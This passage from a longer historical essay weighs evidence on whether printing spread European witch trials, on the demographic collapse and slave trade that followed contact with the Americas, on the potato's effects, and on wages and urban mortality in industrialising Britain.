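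They measured exposure to the book in two ways. One was the number of editions printed anywhere in the previous ten years. The other gave more weight to editions printed nearby:

**exposure = sum over printing cities of (recent editions ÷ √distance)**

An edition printed 100 kilometres away therefore counts twice as much as one printed 400 kilometres away. The sociologists measured exposure to other cities' trials in the same two ways and controlled for religious battles, weather, trade links and forms of government.

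| Difference between cities or years | Odds of a first trial |
|---|---|
| 2.8 recent editions instead of the average 1.1 | 30% higher |
| More direct trade links than average* | 27% higher |
| More links to well-connected cities than average* | About 13 times as high |
| Free or imperial city | About 6 times as high |
| Member of the Hanseatic League, a group of trading cities | 82% lower |

*By one standard deviation, a common measure of how much cities differ.

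The effect of print was modest. In an average year, about one in a thousand cities that had never tried a witch held its first trial, so 30% higher odds would raise this to about 1.3 in a thousand. Trials in neighbouring cities had a clearer effect, as a city was unlikely to hold its first trial unless others nearby had already held one. At Christmas 1628, for example, Protestants in Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches because Bamberg and Würzburg were doing so.

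Distance from the printing cities made no difference. The sociologists suggest that books travel easily, which fits the rapid spread of Luther's pamphlets. But the finding on print then depends entirely on the first measure, the number of recent editions, which is the same for every city in a given year. Anything else that rose and fell with that number across the Empire could have produced the same result.

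Printers may also have reissued the book because witch-hunting had created a market for it. The sociologists reply that only five of the nine printing cities held trials, and that three of those five held none after 1489. Local demand alone is therefore unlikely to explain the reprints, but printers could also sell to judges elsewhere.

If the association were entirely causal, the odds of a first trial would have been about 15% lower with no recent editions than with the average number. Fifteen percent of the 45,000 executions would be nearly 7,000 deaths, but this is only a rough indication. The study counts first trials, not deaths, so a city that tried one woman and released her counts the same as one that burned hundreds. The data also leave out villages and small towns, and nobody knows how many copies printers made or which judges owned one.

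Many historians doubt that the book had much influence. Times Higher Education's *Malevolent manual for bloodshed and torture*, a review of two modern translations, reports that both translators thought it did little to stir up witch-hunting. Milestone Documents' *Henricus Institoris and Jacobus Sprenger* notes that nobody translated it from Latin until the twentieth century, and that the main hunts came about a century after it appeared. Printers also sold the opposing view. In 1489 the lawyer Ulrich Molitor warned that confessions under torture were often false, and his book went through many printings in the 1490s.

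Educated judges could read Latin, however, and some certainly used the *Malleus*. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489, and authorities in Trier relied on it to justify trials in the 1580s.

### Competition between churches

Leeson and Russ attribute the trials to competition between Catholics and Protestants. Where neither church could outlaw the other, each had to attract followers, and it prosecuted witches to show that it could protect people from the devil. They compare this to American parties campaigning hardest in closely contested states. In Spain, Italy and Portugal, the Catholic Church had no serious rival and its inquisitors concentrated on heretics, and Portugal executed only seven witches.

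To test the idea, Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people tried in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. No adequate figures exist for church membership, so they used 424 battles in the religious wars to measure how fiercely the churches competed. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8% more people being tried. The figure fell to 3% once they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them. The number of trials in a decade was not associated with battles in the following two decades, which makes it less likely that trials and battles were both following the same long-term trend.

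The theory also fits the timing of the trials. They increased slowly after 1520, as the Reformation spread, and surged around 1555, when the Peace of Augsburg left many territories in dispute. They fell sharply around 1650, after the Peace of Westphalia had settled most of those disputes.

But battles account for only about 6% of the variation in trials between countries and decades. The Netherlands had 54 battles and 369 recorded defendants, while Switzerland had 4 battles and 9,796 defendants. Trials also peaked around 1590 and 1610, during a lull in the fighting. Leeson and Russ reasonably call this lull a religious cold war, but that makes battles a poor measure of competition in some of the worst years. The sociologists found that cities close to recent battles were less likely to begin trials.

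Competition helps explain where and when trials took place, but not why Catholic and Protestant courts accused people of the same conspiracy. A shared printed literature explains that better. Print does little, however, to explain why Italy had so few trials. Standard Ebooks' *A Note Upon the Bibliography of the Malleus Maleficarum* lists editions printed in Venice in 1574 and 1576, yet Leeson and Russ found only 604 defendants and 60 deaths in Italy, in a population of 12 million.

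The sociologists took their records of trials and battles from Leeson and Russ, so the two studies are not independent, and gaps in those records could distort both sets of results. The records are probably most complete for the Rhineland, which may exaggerate how much the trials clustered there.

### Local courts and the cost of a trial

Johnson and Koyama argue that witch trials were more common where central government was weak. A local judge who gave in to popular fear could start a panic in the next district without having to deal with it. A national court had to consider the disorder in both places, so it had more reason to insist on proper evidence, even if its judges believed in witches.

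"Taxes, Lawyers, and the Decline of Witch Trials in France" uses tax revenue to measure the strength of royal government in 21 French regions between 1550 and 1700. When a region's tax revenue rose by one standard deviation, it had about half as many witch trials. Twelve regions held trials between 1550 and 1609, seven between 1610 and 1649, and three between 1650 and 1700.

Prosperity might have raised taxes and reduced trials at the same time, so Johnson and Koyama used an instrumental variable, which was whether a region had kept its own assembly to negotiate taxes with the king. Regions with assemblies paid much less tax and had more trials. Soldiers from the two groups of regions were equally tall, which suggests similar living standards. But France had acquired most of the regions with assemblies later than the others, and many lay on its borders. Their laws and religious conflicts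 could have affected trials independently of taxes, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of each region over time.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Across six countries, Leeson and Russ found that higher taxes were associated with fewer trials in total, but not fewer per person. In the Empire, the self-governing free and imperial cities were especially likely to hold trials, but the Hanseatic cities, many of them also largely independent, were not.

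Central control did not always protect people from witch trials. Local authorities in Scotland normally needed permission from Edinburgh to try someone for witchcraft, but Leeson and Russ record 3,563 defendants in Scotland, more than 20 times as many per head as in France. About 85% of Scottish suspects were women.

In Scotland, witch trials were more common after warm years, which were good for farming. This also contradicts the common theory that people blamed witches for bad harvests. The economist Cornelius Christian (2017), in *Elites, Weather Shocks, and Witchcraft Trials in Scotland*, studied the years 1563 to 1727 and found that when the average temperature over five years rose by one standard deviation, a county's chance of holding a trial in a given year rose by about 4 percentage points.

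Christian's explanation is that trials were expensive and local landowners and merchants paid for them. In 1596 it cost £20 to imprison a suspected witch in Aberdeen, or 120 days' wages for a labourer. Trials increased when the prices of wool and herring rose, which enriched these local elites, but showed no clear relation to the price of oats, the main food of the poor. Some of the estimates for oats are less precise than those for wool but about as large, so the contrast is weaker than it appears. The finding on temperature is firmer and suggests that widespread fear of witches led to more executions when someone could afford to prosecute.

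### Why the timing matters

Printers issued about half the editions of the *Malleus* by 1520, when courts were trying very few witches. They didn't print it again until 1574, almost two decades after the surge in trials began around 1555. The new editions therefore look at least partly like a response to witch-hunting already under way.

The early copies could still have had a delayed effect. By the 1520s the *Malleus* was the standard work on witchcraft in central European libraries, where clergy and future judges could read it. The sociologists found no immediate rise in trials after new editions, which is consistent with people learning from the book slowly. But the Reformation divided the Empire in the seven decades between the first edition and the surge, so the book cannot explain the surge on its own.

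Printing was clearly not enough to cause mass witch trials. Italy had many presses but few trials, and the trials faded after 1650 while Europe's output of books kept growing. Courts and crowds also did not need printing to kill supposed witches. Courts between Lyon, Lucerne and Freiburg were already trying some around 1400, half a century before Gutenberg's press. In Tanzania, Christian notes, relatives and neighbours have killed suspected witches without any trial.

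Print may have been more important for the scale of the trials. The early trials stayed mostly within one mountainous region, while the later ones spread across much of the continent and followed similar procedures. Judges so far apart probably could not have learned the same theory as quickly from manuscripts. This supports attributing some of the deaths to print, but the evidence is too weak to show whether the share was much above or below the 15% suggested by the city study.

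### How the trials ended

Trials ended mainly because higher courts demanded better evidence. The Parlement of Paris, the highest court in France, began to restrain local witch-hunts in 1588, according to the historian Alfred Soman. That year it banned testing suspects in water and proposed that every witchcraft case be open to appeal. Johnson and Koyama report that the court upheld 74 of the 249 death sentences it reviewed before 1600, and fewer than 5% between 1611 and 1640.

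Royal ministers later intervened as well. In 1670 a young weaver named Bacqué toured about 30 villages in south-western France with two judges from a regional court. The inhabitants filed past him, and he identified 6,210 of them as witches. After the judges began proceedings, the finance minister, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, had Bacqué imprisoned in the Bastille and cancelled the prosecutions.

In Scotland, lawyers came to distrust confessions made under torture. They also learned that professional witch-finders, who pricked suspects with pins to look for a spot where they felt no pain, were committing fraud.

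Belief in witches lasted longer than the trials. The historian James Hannam notes that fewer trials did not necessarily mean less belief, and as late as 1769 the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that denying witchcraft contradicted the Bible. The authorities also did not need to suppress the *Malleus* to end the trials. Its last early printing came in 1669, more than 40 years after the final execution under the Parlement of Paris.

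The adjustment lag depends on when the count begins. The Parlement acted 101 years after Kramer published his book, but only about 33 years after trials surged across Europe. Other courts took much longer. Louis XIV decriminalized witchcraft in France in 1682, but Campos (2021) found that the high court of Normandy kept prosecuting it until 1715, partly to defend its independence from the king. According to *The End of Witchcraft Prosecution*, the last executions took place in 1609 in the Dutch Republic, 1684 in England, 1706 in Scotland and 1782 in Switzerland.

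## The crossing to the Americas: epidemics, conquest and new crops

Europe's wars of religion killed millions of people. Over roughly the same period, the Indigenous population of the Americas fell by about 50 million. Most died of diseases that Europeans brought unintentionally. Europeans also conquered the survivors, took their land and forced them to work, and historians disagree about how many more people would have lived if Europeans had behaved differently.

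### Ships, navigation and guns

Norse sailors reached Newfoundland about 500 years before Christopher Columbus reached the Caribbean in 1492, but they came in small numbers and soon left. By Columbus's time, Iberian shipbuilders were making vessels that could carry months of supplies and sail closer to the wind than earlier ships. Navigators steered by compass and judged their latitude from the height of the Pole Star. They had also learned that steady winds blow west from the Canary Islands and east further north, so a crew could expect to get home. Columbus crossed from the Canaries in five weeks, and in 1493 he went back with 17 ships and more than a thousand people.

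Regular traffic also helped spread disease. Smallpox runs its course in about a month, and most European adults had already survived it, so a small crew was unlikely to arrive with anyone still infected. The risk rose as ships crossed more often with more passengers, some of them children. Smallpox reached the Caribbean in 1518.

Guns probably mattered less than ships. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and a few cannon. Early firearms were slow to load. Steel swords, horses and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies did more than guns to defeat the Aztec Empire. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, the year before the city fell.

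### Why contact was so deadly

*Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) traces most of the new diseases to farm animals. Because the Americas had few farm animals, far fewer diseases travelled the other way. Europeans usually caught smallpox or measles in childhood, and those who survived were immune. In the Americas, people of all ages fell ill at once, leaving few to nurse the sick or bring in the harvest.

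The first outbreak of such a disease often killed 30% of a population or more. Koch and colleagues count at least eight major diseases. If each killed 30% of the people left by the one before, the share still alive at the end would be:

**0.7 × 0.7 × … (eight times) = 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06**

About 94% would die if every disease reached everyone and the population never recovered between epidemics. This is only an illustration, but it shows how the Americas could lose a far larger share of their people than Europe lost to the Black Death, a single disease that killed 30% to 50%.

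Births fell as well. *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650* (Newson, 1993) points out that the epidemics killed many adults of childbearing age, and that widows and widowers in small communities struggled to find new partners. Even a 1% annual decline halves a population in about 70 years.

### How Koch and colleagues reached their estimate

Nobody took a census before contact, and the first comprehensive one in Mexico came in 1568, after several epidemics. Researchers therefore estimate the earlier population from tribute lists, baptism records, reported army sizes and the remains of houses. Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions and calculated the total for every possible combination of one estimate per region. The median total was 60.5 million people in 1492, and half of the totals lay between 44.8 million and 78.2 million.

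For 1600 they used 6 million, the median of earlier estimates. The difference is 54.5 million people, or 90% of the population, with a range of 39.0 million to 72.4 million. The more familiar figure of 56 million comes from the paper's list of highlights, reproduced in the New Savanna blog post *The origins of the Anthropcene and of the modern world* (2019). Either figure is about a tenth of the world's population at the time, according to The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population*.

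The range shows how much scholars disagree, but their estimates could all be too high or all too low. Koch and colleagues gave good and bad studies equal weight. They found only seven regional estimates for the period after the epidemics, none of them for Amazonia, so the range captures almost none of the uncertainty about the number of survivors.

The 54.5 million is also a fall in population, not a count of deaths. Nearly everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway, so the figure measures how far later generations fell short of replacing them. It includes children who were never born. On average the population shrank by about 210 per 10,000 people a year for more than a century, roughly twice the Empire's death rate in the Thirty Years' War.

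Koch and colleagues also looked for signs of the collapse in the atmosphere. They calculate that forest and other vegetation grew back over 56 million hectares of abandoned land, an area about the size of France. This would have removed 3.5 parts per million of carbon dioxide from the air, out of the 7 to 10 parts per million drop recorded in Antarctic ice cores. If they are right, the deaths in the Americas slightly deepened the cold that was ruining harvests in Europe. But the calculation is a weak check on the number of people, because it depends on how much land each person used, and earlier reconstructions differ on that by a factor of 35.

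### High counts and low counts

Newson describes how estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 changed over the twentieth century. In the 1920s, scholars who knew Mexico and the Andes thought it might have reached 50 million. In the following decades, sceptics, many of whom worked on North America, dismissed early Spanish accounts as exaggerated and played down the role of disease. One of them, Alfred Kroeber, estimated 8.4 million. Woodrow Borah and Sherburne Cook then used tribute records to argue that central Mexico alone had 25 million people.

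In 1966 Henry Dobyns produced the highest estimates of the Indigenous population before the epidemics, 90 million to 112.5 million. He estimated that about 4.5 million people were left when the population was at its lowest, then multiplied by 20 or 25 to allow for the epidemics. But his method depends on an assumed rate of decline, which is the point in dispute, and local losses varied enormously. In the central Andean highlands, between a quarter and a third of the original population remained in 1571, while on the nearby coast only about one person in 58 remained.

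The table applies the same figure of 6 million survivors in 1600 to five of these estimates.

| Estimate | People in 1492 | Fall by 1600 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroeber, 1939 | 8.4 million | 2.4 million | 29% |
| Ángel Rosenblat, 1954 | 13.4 million | 7.4 million | 55% |
| William Denevan, 1992 | 53.9 million | 47.9 million | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues, 2019 | 60.5 million | 54.5 million | 90% |
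| Dobyns, 1966 (upper figure) | 112.6 million | 106.6 million | 95% |

The highest estimate of the death toll is 44 times the lowest, but most researchers now reject the low estimates, and few accept Dobyns's high one. Among estimates that assume a starting population above 40 million, the share lost is always between 85% and 95%. Historians therefore know the danger to an individual much better than the number of dead.

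Some of the apparent loss may come from errors in the records. Macmillan's *Indigenous Population Loss and Economic Exploitation* notes that many people fled their communities, or registered as mixed race, to escape forced labour. This could hardly account for a 90% fall, but it is reason to distrust exact ratios.

### Evidence from DNA and archaeology

The largest recent revision to population estimates is for the Caribbean. The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas reported 4 million people on Hispaniola, the island now shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic. Geneticists estimated the population from long stretches of DNA shared by people buried on different islands. People in smaller populations share more of these stretches because their common ancestors lived more recently. The Florida Museum reports the result as 10,000 to 50,000 people on Hispaniola and Puerto Rico combined.

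*Haplotype-based inference of recent effective population size* describes a second genetic method that gives roughly similar results. But both methods estimate the effective population size, which is roughly the number of people having children needed to explain the DNA. To get a headcount, the team multiplied this by 3 to 10. The first Spanish census of Hispaniola, in 1508, found 60,000 Indigenous people after 16 years of decline. Unless that census was badly wrong, the DNA estimate is too low, though 4 million still looks far too high. The hemisphere's total hardly changes either way, since most estimates for the whole Caribbean are below half a million.

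Archaeological evidence suggests that epidemics did not always spread far ahead of European settlers. Matthew Liebmann and his colleagues studied 18 Jemez villages in what is now New Mexico. Harvard Gazette (2016) reports that Europeans first reached the region in 1539, but that the population did not collapse until after 1620, when missionaries were living among the Jemez. It then fell from about 6,500 to fewer than 900 in 60 years. Much of North America followed a similarly late timetable. The historian Kathleen DuVal told Nautilus that Native people were still the majority on the continent until the mid-1700s. A calculation that ends in 1600 therefore fits North America poorly.

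The population was not stable before contact either. In 2025 archaeologists used radiocarbon dates to track the population of what is now the United States. Archaeology's *Making History* reports a decline of at least 30% from a peak reached by about 1150. DRI's *New Study Traces Indigenous Population Shifts in North America Before Europeans* attributes this to drought, disease, emigration and warfare, and describes a brief recovery around 1500 before the sharp fall that followed contact. The earlier decline makes it harder to estimate how many people would have lived there in 1600 without Europeans, but it can't explain why a recovering population collapsed.

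DNA evidence confirms that the collapse happened in places far apart. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity* estimates that the effective population in southern Mexico fell by about 95% from a peak roughly a thousand years ago to a low around 1800, though the sample was only 33 people. *A time transect of exomes from a Native American population* reports a 57% fall on the Northwest Coast. These percentages don't directly measure the share of people who died.

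### Disease and human decisions

Livi-Bacci (2006) argues in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* that disease alone can't explain why some peoples fared so much worse than others. The Taíno of the Caribbean were close to extinction before smallpox arrived, while the Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics. In Peru, civil wars were the main cause of decline in the first two decades of Spanish rule.

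These comparisons are good evidence that treatment mattered, but they can't show that disease was a minor cause. All three peoples were exposed to European diseases sooner or later, so differences between them mostly reflect other causes. The Taíno case is also less clear than it looks, because Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak on Hispaniola to 1497. Newson found that coastal lowlands lost more people than highlands in Mexico, Peru and Ecuador, which could be due to either plantation labour or diseases that thrive in hot places.

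Smallpox killed 20% to 25% of Iceland's people between 1707 and 1709, which gives a rough idea of what a new epidemic does without an invasion. In Mexico, smallpox killed 30% to 50% of the population in 1520, and a later epidemic, which the Mexicans called cocoliztli, killed perhaps 80% from 1545 to 1548. The diseases and populations differed, so the comparison only suggests that conquest raised the death toll. But people who are hungry, overworked or driven from their homes die more easily of infections, and many of the deaths probably would not have happened without both the disease and the conquest.

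Colonisers chose to use forced labour. W. W. Norton's *The Americas Join the Global Web* estimates that 2 million to 4 million Indigenous people were enslaved between 1500 and 1800. The Spanish crown banned most new enslavement of Indigenous people in 1542, fifty years after Columbus landed, but officials then drafted villagers to work in mines and fields for part of each year.

The epidemics became less deadly mainly because later generations caught the diseases as children and acquired immunity. The population began to recover in Mexico in the 1620s and 1630s, but in Peru only after 1750. Smallpox vaccine reached Spanish America in 1804.

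### The Atlantic slave trade

The collapse left mines and plantations short of workers, and Europeans filled many of the places with captives from Africa. SlaveVoyages, a public database, holds records of 36,000 slave voyages. Its researchers estimate that, including voyages missing from the archives, ships took 12.5 million people from Africa and landed 10.7 million, mostly in the Americas. Misevich, Domingues and colleagues (2017), who helped build the database, calculate that four Africans crossed the Atlantic for every European before 1820.

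About 1.8 million captives, or 14.5%, died at sea. For a two-month voyage, that is about 24 deaths per 10,000 people a day, more than twice the peak rate among the Kurdish refugees of 1991. According to Statista, the death rate per voyage was around 30% for most of the sixteenth century and had fallen below 15% by the late eighteenth. But the trade was far larger by then, so the lower death rate did not mean fewer deaths overall.

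The 1.8 million figure excludes everyone who died during capture, on the march to the coast, while waiting for a ship or on the plantations. The trade's full death toll was probably several million higher.

Captives rebelled on at least one voyage in ten. Harris, a historian of the slave trade, notes that most revolts failed but that they forced captains to hire more sailors. Some scholars estimate that the added cost kept about a million people from being shipped.

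Ships made the slave trade possible, but unlike an epidemic, it also required people to finance, stock and crew every voyage. Political decisions ended it while ships were still improving. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, and Spain ended the trade to Cuba only in 1867. Slavery itself lasted in Brazil until 1888, nearly four centuries after Columbus's first voyage.

### What the potato did for the Old World

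Ships also carried American crops across the Atlantic. The potato came from the Andes, and Europeans began to grow it widely as a field crop around 1700. On English farms in the 1760s, half an acre of potatoes could feed a family of five for a year, while feeding them on wheat took 1.7 acres. Potatoes also supplied vitamin C, which grain lacks, and farmers could plant them on land they would otherwise have left fallow.

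Nunn and Qian (2011), in *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization*, compared countries with a lot of land suited to potatoes with countries with little, before and after 1700. This method, difference-in-differences, compares the two groups' changes over time. For example, if the population grew by 50% in potato country and by 30% elsewhere, they would attribute only the extra 20 percentage points to the potato. Soil and climate determine which land is suitable, so the result doesn't depend on which farmers chose to plant the crop. Nunn and Qian concluded that potatoes accounted for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900, and for 27% to 34% of the growth in the share of people living in towns.

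The main difficulty is that Europe had much of the best potato land and was also growing quickly for other reasons. In *Potatoes*, Villalobos and Sevilla (2023) repeated the analysis and found that the potato's share fell to a sixth when they compared countries only with others on the same continent. They still judge the effect to be real. But neighbouring countries tend to resemble each other, which undermined studies of distance from Wittenberg. To deal with this, they relied on a method from the economist Morgan Kelly, who has since told them he no longer trusts it.

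A larger population isn't necessarily safer. Nunn and Qian's evidence on height is more direct, since well-fed children grow taller. In French villages with ideal potato land, the crop made army recruits about half an inch taller. But depending on potatoes was dangerous. When blight destroyed the Irish crop from 1845, about a million people died.

### Potatoes and war

Cheaper food could make war less or more likely. If the same field feeds more people, land is less worth fighting over, and better wages give men a reason to stay at home. But rulers can also feed larger armies. Potatoes may also have made wars less deadly for villagers, because soldiers found it harder to dig up a crop than to seize stored grain.

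Iyigun, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400–1900*, mapped battles in Europe, North Africa and the Near East. They divided the map into 274 squares, each 400 kilometres wide, and counted the conflicts in each 50-year period. After 1700, squares with land better suited to potatoes became more peaceful than the rest. A square one standard deviation more suitable than another had 1.74 fewer conflicts per period, compared with an average of 1.79 across all squares. In an earlier version, *The Long-run Effects of Agricultural Productivity on Conflict, 1400-1900*, Iyigun, Nunn and Qian attributed the decline mainly to fewer civil conflicts.

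Fighting might simply have moved from potato-growing areas to places nearby. Iyigun and colleagues tested for this using squares 800 kilometres across, and the result held. But when they accounted for potato land in neighbouring squares, their main estimate shrank by a fifth and was no longer statistically significant. They also counted battles, not deaths, so their result cannot be used to estimate lives saved.

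More importantly for a global count, the study left out 1,191 colonial battles on land and at sea. The historian William McNeill argued that potatoes, by feeding Europe's growing population, helped a few European nations to dominate most of the world between 1750 and 1950. If so, the crop may have brought peace to European villages while helping Europeans wage wars elsewhere, and the study could not detect that second effect.

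### Who paid and who gained

Andean farmers had domesticated the potato, but Peru's Indigenous population fell from about 9 million to 600,000 by 1620 and was only beginning to recover when potatoes were becoming a major crop in France, Austria and Russia. English consumers gained cheap sugar and tobacco, much of which enslaved Africans grew. Some of the benefits reached Africa and Asia, where farmers adopted maize, cassava and sweet potatoes. But the people who gained were mostly on different continents from those who were harmed, and most of those who gained lived at least two centuries after the collapse began.

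Villalobos and Sevilla's main estimate is that about a fifth of the people living in the Old World in 1900 would not have been alive without potatoes. That is several times the number of people the Americas lost. The exchange could be called a success if judged only by the size of the human population, but the comparison makes little sense for safety, because births in Prussia in 1800 did nothing to reduce the danger to people in Mexico in 1545.

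### Whether the case belongs in the comparison

One view is that the crossing to the Americas is not a case of new technology making the societies that adopted it less safe. The epidemics struck societies that had not adopted ocean-going ships. People died because two populations had lived apart for more than 10,000 years, and only one of them had lived with smallpox. Any lasting contact would have had much the same effect, and it could happen on this scale only once. A short delay would not have helped much either. A Portuguese fleet bound for India reached Brazil in 1500, so Europeans would soon have found the Americas without Columbus.

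The opposite view is that ships were a cause of the deaths from disease because they ended the separation. A technology can do its worst harm to people outside the society that uses it, and leaving such cases out would make past technologies look safer than they were. Livi-Bacci's work also suggests that much of the harm came from how Europeans used their power. The bookseller Schweitzer Online summarises his book on the conquest as arguing that the catastrophe was "not the inevitable outcome of contact". A delay of three centuries, unlike one of twenty years, might have saved millions of people, because the first ships could have carried vaccine.

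Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different deaths. The slave trade and forced labour belong in any comparison, since people used ships and weapons to exploit others for profit over several centuries. The epidemics are a much poorer guide to what happens when a society adopts an invention. Leaving out the epidemics would reduce the deaths this case adds to the historical total from around 50 million to perhaps 5 to 10 million.

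## Steam-powered factories: wages, city deaths and riots

Slave plantations in the American South supplied the cotton for Britain's first great factory industry. The American cotton crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821 and became the main source for the mills of Lancashire, in north-west England. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) points out that economic historians have often described this boom without mentioning the forced migration of enslaved people that went with it.

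In Britain, between about 1780 and 1870, machines destroyed skilled trades, children worked long hours in mills, and millions of people moved to towns with few sewers and heavy coal smoke. Disease killed a great many people in these towns, though historians disagree about how much of it to blame on industry. Very few people died in riots over machinery.

### What happened to the weavers

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours of work. Machines cut this to about 2,000 hours in 1780 and 300 around 1795. Hand spinners lost their trade, but many switched to weaving because cheap yarn had created so much demand for weavers, who still worked at home on handlooms. Acemoglu and Johnson call the two decades before 1800 a golden age, when a weaver may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

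Weavers' average earnings then fell from 240 pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. After adjusting for prices, they had by then lost about three-quarters of their peak income. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a week's pay bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

The power loom came too late to explain the early part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay, although it usually gets the blame. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820, when 240,000 people were still weaving by hand. The number of handloom weavers had risen by almost a third since 1806 because the trade was easy to learn, and competition among them must have pushed down their pay. War with France also disrupted exports. Power looms did more damage later, as their number grew to at least 100,000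 by 1833. Weavers' earnings had fallen to 75 pence by 1830.

Weavers who worked at home could not easily move into factories. Factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Many weavers also refused factory work. The historian E. P. Thompson stressed that weavers at home worked beside their families and set their own hours, and that they gave up both in a factory.

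Children had always worked on farms and at the family loom. But research by the economic historian Jane Humphries, cited by Acemoglu and Johnson, found an upsurge in child labour among people born between 1791 and 1850, especially in factories and mines. Some of these children died or lost limbs in accidents. This harm is harder to count than the weavers' losses because injury records from the period are much worse than wage records.

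### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, whose family part-owned a cotton mill in Manchester, wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009) uses the title of his paper, *Engels' pause*, as a name for the decades when output per worker in Britain rose much faster than real wages (pay adjusted for prices).

| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
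|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Between 1800 and 1830, output per worker grew by 0.63% a year, but real wages did not grow. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the mid-nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60% to 50%, and landowners' share also fell.

Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and its end with a model of the whole economy. New machinery made capital more valuable, so profits rose, and owners invested part of those profits in more machinery. By about 1850 they had built up as much capital as the new technology required, and wages then rose in line with productivity. On this account, inequality was part of how the industrial revolution worked and would have eased without any change in the law.

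Gregory Clark believes that wages rose faster than Allen thinks and output grew more slowly, so workers gained the most. Acemoglu and Johnson compare several wage and price series for 1770 to 1833 and find that real wages rose by between 8% and 40%, depending on the series. Even a 40% rise over that period is only about half a percent a year.

There is more disagreement about why wages grew so slowly. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars made food expensive, and until 1846 the Corn Laws restricted grain imports. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, separates what a wage costs an employer from what it buys a worker. If the price of cloth falls while bread stays expensive, a mill owner has to sell more cloth to pay the same wage, but the worker can buy no more bread. Crafts finds that wages measured against the prices of what workers produced roughly kept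 up with productivity, and that labour's share of national income changed little. If so, owners did not take most of the productivity gains, which were modest.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that productivity grew by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. They blame population growth for the stagnant wages. In the simplest version of their model:

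**real wage = (1 − α) × productivity × (land ÷ workers)^α**

The number α measures how much a shortage of land limits production. If α is 0.5, doubling the number of workers cuts the real wage by 29% unless productivity rises. England's population doubled between 1740 and 1821. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α fell by about half between 1760 and 1860, as coal replaced energy sources that took up land, so population growth lowered wages less and less.

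The model assumes that competition among employers sets pay, so it can't show whether employers used their power to keep wages down. But it does imply that if population was going to grow anyway, wages would have fallen without the new machinery. Davenport (2021), in *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870*, reports the demographer Tony Wrigley's view that population growth of more than 1% a year would have brought hunger in any earlier period. So even if wages stayed flat, the machinery may have made people safer than they would have been without it.

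### Deaths in the towns

Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and its sewers and water supply did not keep up. In parts of the town, 7,095 people shared 33 privies. Szreter and Mooney argued in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998) that fast-growing industrial towns became deadlier in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. They estimated life expectancy at birth in towns of more than 100,000 people at 29 to 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, according to *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* (Davenport, 2020). Life expectancy in England and Wales as a whole was about 41.

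Around 1840, 35 in every 1,000 people died each year in Manchester's urban districts, compared with 21 in the surrounding rural districts. For the 164,000 people in the urban districts, that difference meant about 2,300 extra deaths a year, or 140 per 10,000. That rate is higher than the death rate from the Thirty Years' War in the Holy Roman Empire, though the calculation ignores differences in age between the urban and rural populations.

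But towns had been deadlier than the countryside long before factories. Life expectancy in London was probably between 18 and 22 years in the early and middle eighteenth century. Infants in small market towns at that time died at about the same rate as infants in Liverpool, the most notorious Victorian city, in the 1850s. Urban death rates then fell between about 1750 and 1820, while industry was spreading, partly because inoculation and vaccination reduced smallpox. The right comparison for Manchester in 1840 may be a city of the same size in 1740, which would have been deadlier.

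Historians still dispute whether the towns deteriorated again after 1820. Davenport notes that Szreter and Mooney's estimate for the 1830s rested on Glasgow alone, and their estimate for the 1840s on Liverpool and Manchester, the two deadliest large towns in England. She recalculated life expectancy in seven English towns for 1838 to 1844. Liverpool's was 27 and Manchester's 28, but the average for all seven was 33, and it was still 33 in the 1860s. This is good evidence against a crisis confined to the 1830s and 1840s, but it can't rule out a fall just before 1838, when the data for large towns begin.

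Deaths of children aged one to four did rise in the 1830s, but they also rose in rural Devon, and in Stockholm in the 1840s, when the city was hardly growing. Davenport suggests that scarlet fever had become more virulent. Szreter and Mooney (2020) argue in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends. A Reply to Romola Davenport* that the disease had no significant recorded effect until the 1840s and was at its worst in the 1850s, too late to explain the rise. That is a strong objection to scarlet fever as the main cause, but bad government in industrial towns can't explain the rise in rural Devon.

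Industry probably did more harm by drawing people into towns than by making the towns worse. England's urban population grew from 4.2 million to 14 million between about 1820 and 1870. Each additional death per 1,000 townspeople a year would add up to about 450,000 deaths over those 50 years. The number of deaths caused by industry therefore depends heavily on where these people would otherwise have lived, and whether they would have had enough to eat there.

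Coal smoke also damaged people's lungs. It was often thickest where housing was most crowded, so a town's death rate alone can't show how many people the smoke killed.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

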